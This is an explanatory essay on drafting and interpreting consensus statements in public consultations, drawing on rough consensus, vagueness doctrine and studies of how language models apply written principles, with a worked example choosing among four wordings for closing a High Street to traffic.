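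Suppose that 100 engineers approve a protocol and five say that it will congest the network. If nobody responds to the five, there is no consensus. If the group discusses the problem and decides that it is real but not worth fixing, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the five still object, and they can appeal. Now suppose that someone who has lost an argument recruits 100 colleagues to post messages of support. If the colleagues have nothing to add when the chair asks for their reasons, five people can still prevail against 100.

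Resnick advises chairs to replace "Is everyone OK with choice A?" with "Can anyone not live with choice A?" The second question separates people who merely prefer something else from people who see a serious fault. He also rejects deals in which two sides each drop an objection to the other's proposal, since that leaves both faults in place. By this standard, offering small firms payroll tax relief alongside a higher minimum wage is acceptable if the relief deals with the owners' actual complaint about the wage. It is not acceptable if the owners still think the wage will ruin them and have dropped their objection only in exchange for the relief.

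This method suits specific texts, because people can find a congestion problem only in a written protocol. Nobody could raise a technical objection to "The network should be reliable". But the method relies on objections having answers that an informed chair can assess. An owner who says "I can't afford £15" and a worker who says "I can't live on £13" may both be right. Deciding between them requires judging whose loss matters more, and a chair has no special competence to do that. A public consultation can still keep a record of objections and replies alongside a vote.

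### Who decides what an open text means

American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague. One reason for this "void-for-vagueness" doctrine, according to Dong and colleagues, is that ordinary people should not have to guess what a law means. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adds that a clear law also prevents arbitrary enforcement. One of its examples is a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" assemblies, which the Supreme Court rejected in 1971. Such a law lets a police officer decide on the spot which gatherings are crimes.

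The doctrine doesn't apply to consensus statements, because they cannot send anyone to prison, but the worry about arbitrary power still does. He and his colleagues point out that appeals, precedents, published regulations and records of legislative debate limit what officials can do with a vague law. Most consultations publish only a sentence and the percentage who agreed with it, which leaves officials free to choose among the meanings people voted for.

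After the 1995 Quebec referendum, Canada's parliament tried to deal with the problem before any future vote. It passed the Clarity Act, which lets the House of Commons judge whether the question in a proposed referendum on secession is clear enough. The Act also calls for a clear majority but gives no figure, so politicians would have to interpret that too.

Written principles for AI systems are an example of short, general statements that an interpreter applies to thousands of cases. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on such principles using Polis. The process produced more than 1,100 statements and 38,000 votes, according to He and colleagues. The organisers kept statements that reached a threshold of agreement within the opinion groups. They then rewrote them as instructions to choose one response over another,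 because the training method needed that form, so the model learned from sentences that nobody had voted on. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the final text did not include the values of one opinion group, Group B.

He and colleagues tested 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in the same year. Five language models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, including one that told the model to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of conversations. One dissenter among five is a low threshold for disagreement, but the rules were supposed to guide behaviour, and for many of them the verdict depended on which model did the judging.

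Rewording a rule can increase agreement about what it means while making it less specific. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The researchers' system changed this to "not promote or condone", and disagreement among 12 simulated interpretations of the rule fell from 0.265 to 0.027, on a scale where 0 is complete agreement. Most people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. However, a response that mentions slavery without condemning it complies with the new version and arguably violates the original. The new version is clearer, but it is less specific because it rules out fewer responses. Editing a statement after the vote can change it in the same way, so the group should vote again on the revised text.

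Telling the models how to read a rule, such as narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose, also reduced disagreement, though some instructions worked only for some rules. An organiser can add such an instruction in one sentence, like "Where this text is unclear, choose the reading that costs small firms least." Some people will vote against the statement because of that sentence, which shows that it makes the statement more specific.

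Several clear principles can still leave a decision open if they conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, took records of people choosing between two chatbot answers and had language models derive lists of principles that might explain the choices. They then applied each list in different ways, including letting a language model decide from the whole list and choosing the answer that most of the principles favoured. These two methods picked the same answer 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With improved principles, agreement rose to 78%.

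Some of the inconsistency has nothing to do with the lists. When the same model applied the same principle twice, it favoured the same answer only about 80% of the time, while two different models agreed 72% of the time. Even so, Clifford and colleagues conclude that a list of principles can be evaluated only together with whatever applies it. Likewise, a group that approves "Protect small firms" and "Raise low pay" in a consultation has not said what to do when a pay rise would close a shop. Whoever handles that case will decide which principle comes first, unless the group has voted on the order.

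A group can still reasonably leave part of a statement open, but it should choose who will interpret that part as carefully as it chooses the wording.

### Choosing between four wordings

Suppose a council is consulting people about traffic on its High Street. It has run a randomised test of four versions of a statement, graded by specificity, with samples large enough to make sampling error negligible. Of those consulted, 50% are residents, 20% are shopkeepers and 30% are people who drive through the street.

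| Version | Residents | Shopkeepers | Drivers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reduce car traffic on the High Street | 92% | 85% | 80% | 87% |
| 2. ...by closing it to cars at certain times | 85% | 65% | 65% | 75% |
| 3. ...on Saturdays | 80% | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 4. ...from 10 am to 6 pm | 78% | 45% | 60% | 66% |

Going from version 1 to version 4 appears to cost 21 points of agreement. That compares approval of two texts, though, and people will have to live with what the council does. Under version 1 it might narrow the road, which 80% would accept, close it on Saturdays from 10 to 6 (66%), or close it every day (30%). If *p* is the chance of each action and *a* the share who would accept it, the expected acceptance of a general text is the sum of *p* × *a* over all the actions. With chances of 25%, 50% and 25%, that is

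0.25 × 80 + 0.5 × 66 + 0.25 × 30 = 60.5%.

Version 4 does better, at 66%. By choosing it, the council would give up 21 points of approval for the wording and gain about five for the outcome. If the council were more cautious, with an 80% chance of narrowing the road and a 20% chance of the Saturday closure, version 1 would do better, at about 77%. The value of the general wording therefore depends on how well people can predict the council's choice, and on whether the council tends to choose what most of them accept.

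The right choice also depends on what the council will do with the result. The three cases below use the same votes, and their thresholds come from the cost formula, with *s* = 10, 12 and 15. The formula treats everyone alike, so the council has to set the floors separately, by considering how badly a group could suffer and whether anyone could remedy the harm.

| Plan | If it goes wrong | Overall threshold | Floor for each group | Versions that pass |
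|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movable barriers on six Saturdays | Remove the barriers | 50% | 40% | All four |
| Saturday closures for three years | The road can reopen, but failed shops will not | 60% | 50% | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Permanent bollards and rebuilt junctions | Years of work and a large bill | 75% | 60% | 1 and 2 |

For the six-week trial, the council should choose version 4. Most shopkeepers dislike it, but their losses will be small, and the trial will show whether they were right to worry. A vaguer version would gain approval, but the council would still have to set the hours.

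The three-year closure is harder to decide. Version 4 fails because only 45% of shopkeepers approve it, while version 3 passes with 55%. If the council adopted version 3 and let its officers set the hours, they could choose 10 am to 6 pm, which the floor had blocked. To adopt version 3 honestly, the council would have to rule out those hours or give shopkeepers a say in setting them, and then put the amended text to a vote. An evening closure might do better than either version.

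For the permanent works, versions 1 and 2 have enough support but are too vague for an engineer to build from. Versions 3 and 4 are closer to a plan but fall short of both requirements. The council has no mandate to build anything yet. It can publish version 2 as the agreed direction, run the six-week trial, and hold another vote once people have seen the results. If cars are injuring people on the street, that is a reason to start the trial at once, since it offers some protection without committing anyone for decades.

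Publishing a slate would not help the council, because the High Street is either open or closed at noon on Saturday.

### What to publish with the result

The council should set its voting rule, thresholds and floors before the vote and publish them with the date. It should not show running totals during voting. Schifano and Niederberger cite evidence that experts were more likely to move towards the group's opinion after seeing that agreement was above 75%.

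The announcement should also include the results for the versions that lost. Delphi researchers sometimes report such results. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, a British study, set its threshold at 85% in advance, gave statements with 70% to 85% another round, and reported those that still fell short as areas of divergence. For the High Street, a future official could see from the shopkeepers' 45% which reading of the text most of them have already refused.

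Readers also need the exact wording people voted on, any later edits, the main objections with the replies to them, and the name of whoever will interpret the text. For the trial, the announcement might read:

> *We asked residents, shopkeepers and drivers whether to close the High Street to cars on Saturdays from 10 am to 6 pm. Overall, 66% approved, including 78% of residents, 60% of drivers and 45% of shopkeepers. Before the vote, we had required 50% overall and 40% in each group. Many shopkeepers expect to lose customers. We will count visitors and publish the figures, but we will not compensate shops for a six-week trial. The transport officer may change the hours by up to one hour and must publish the reason. This vote does not approve a longer closure.*
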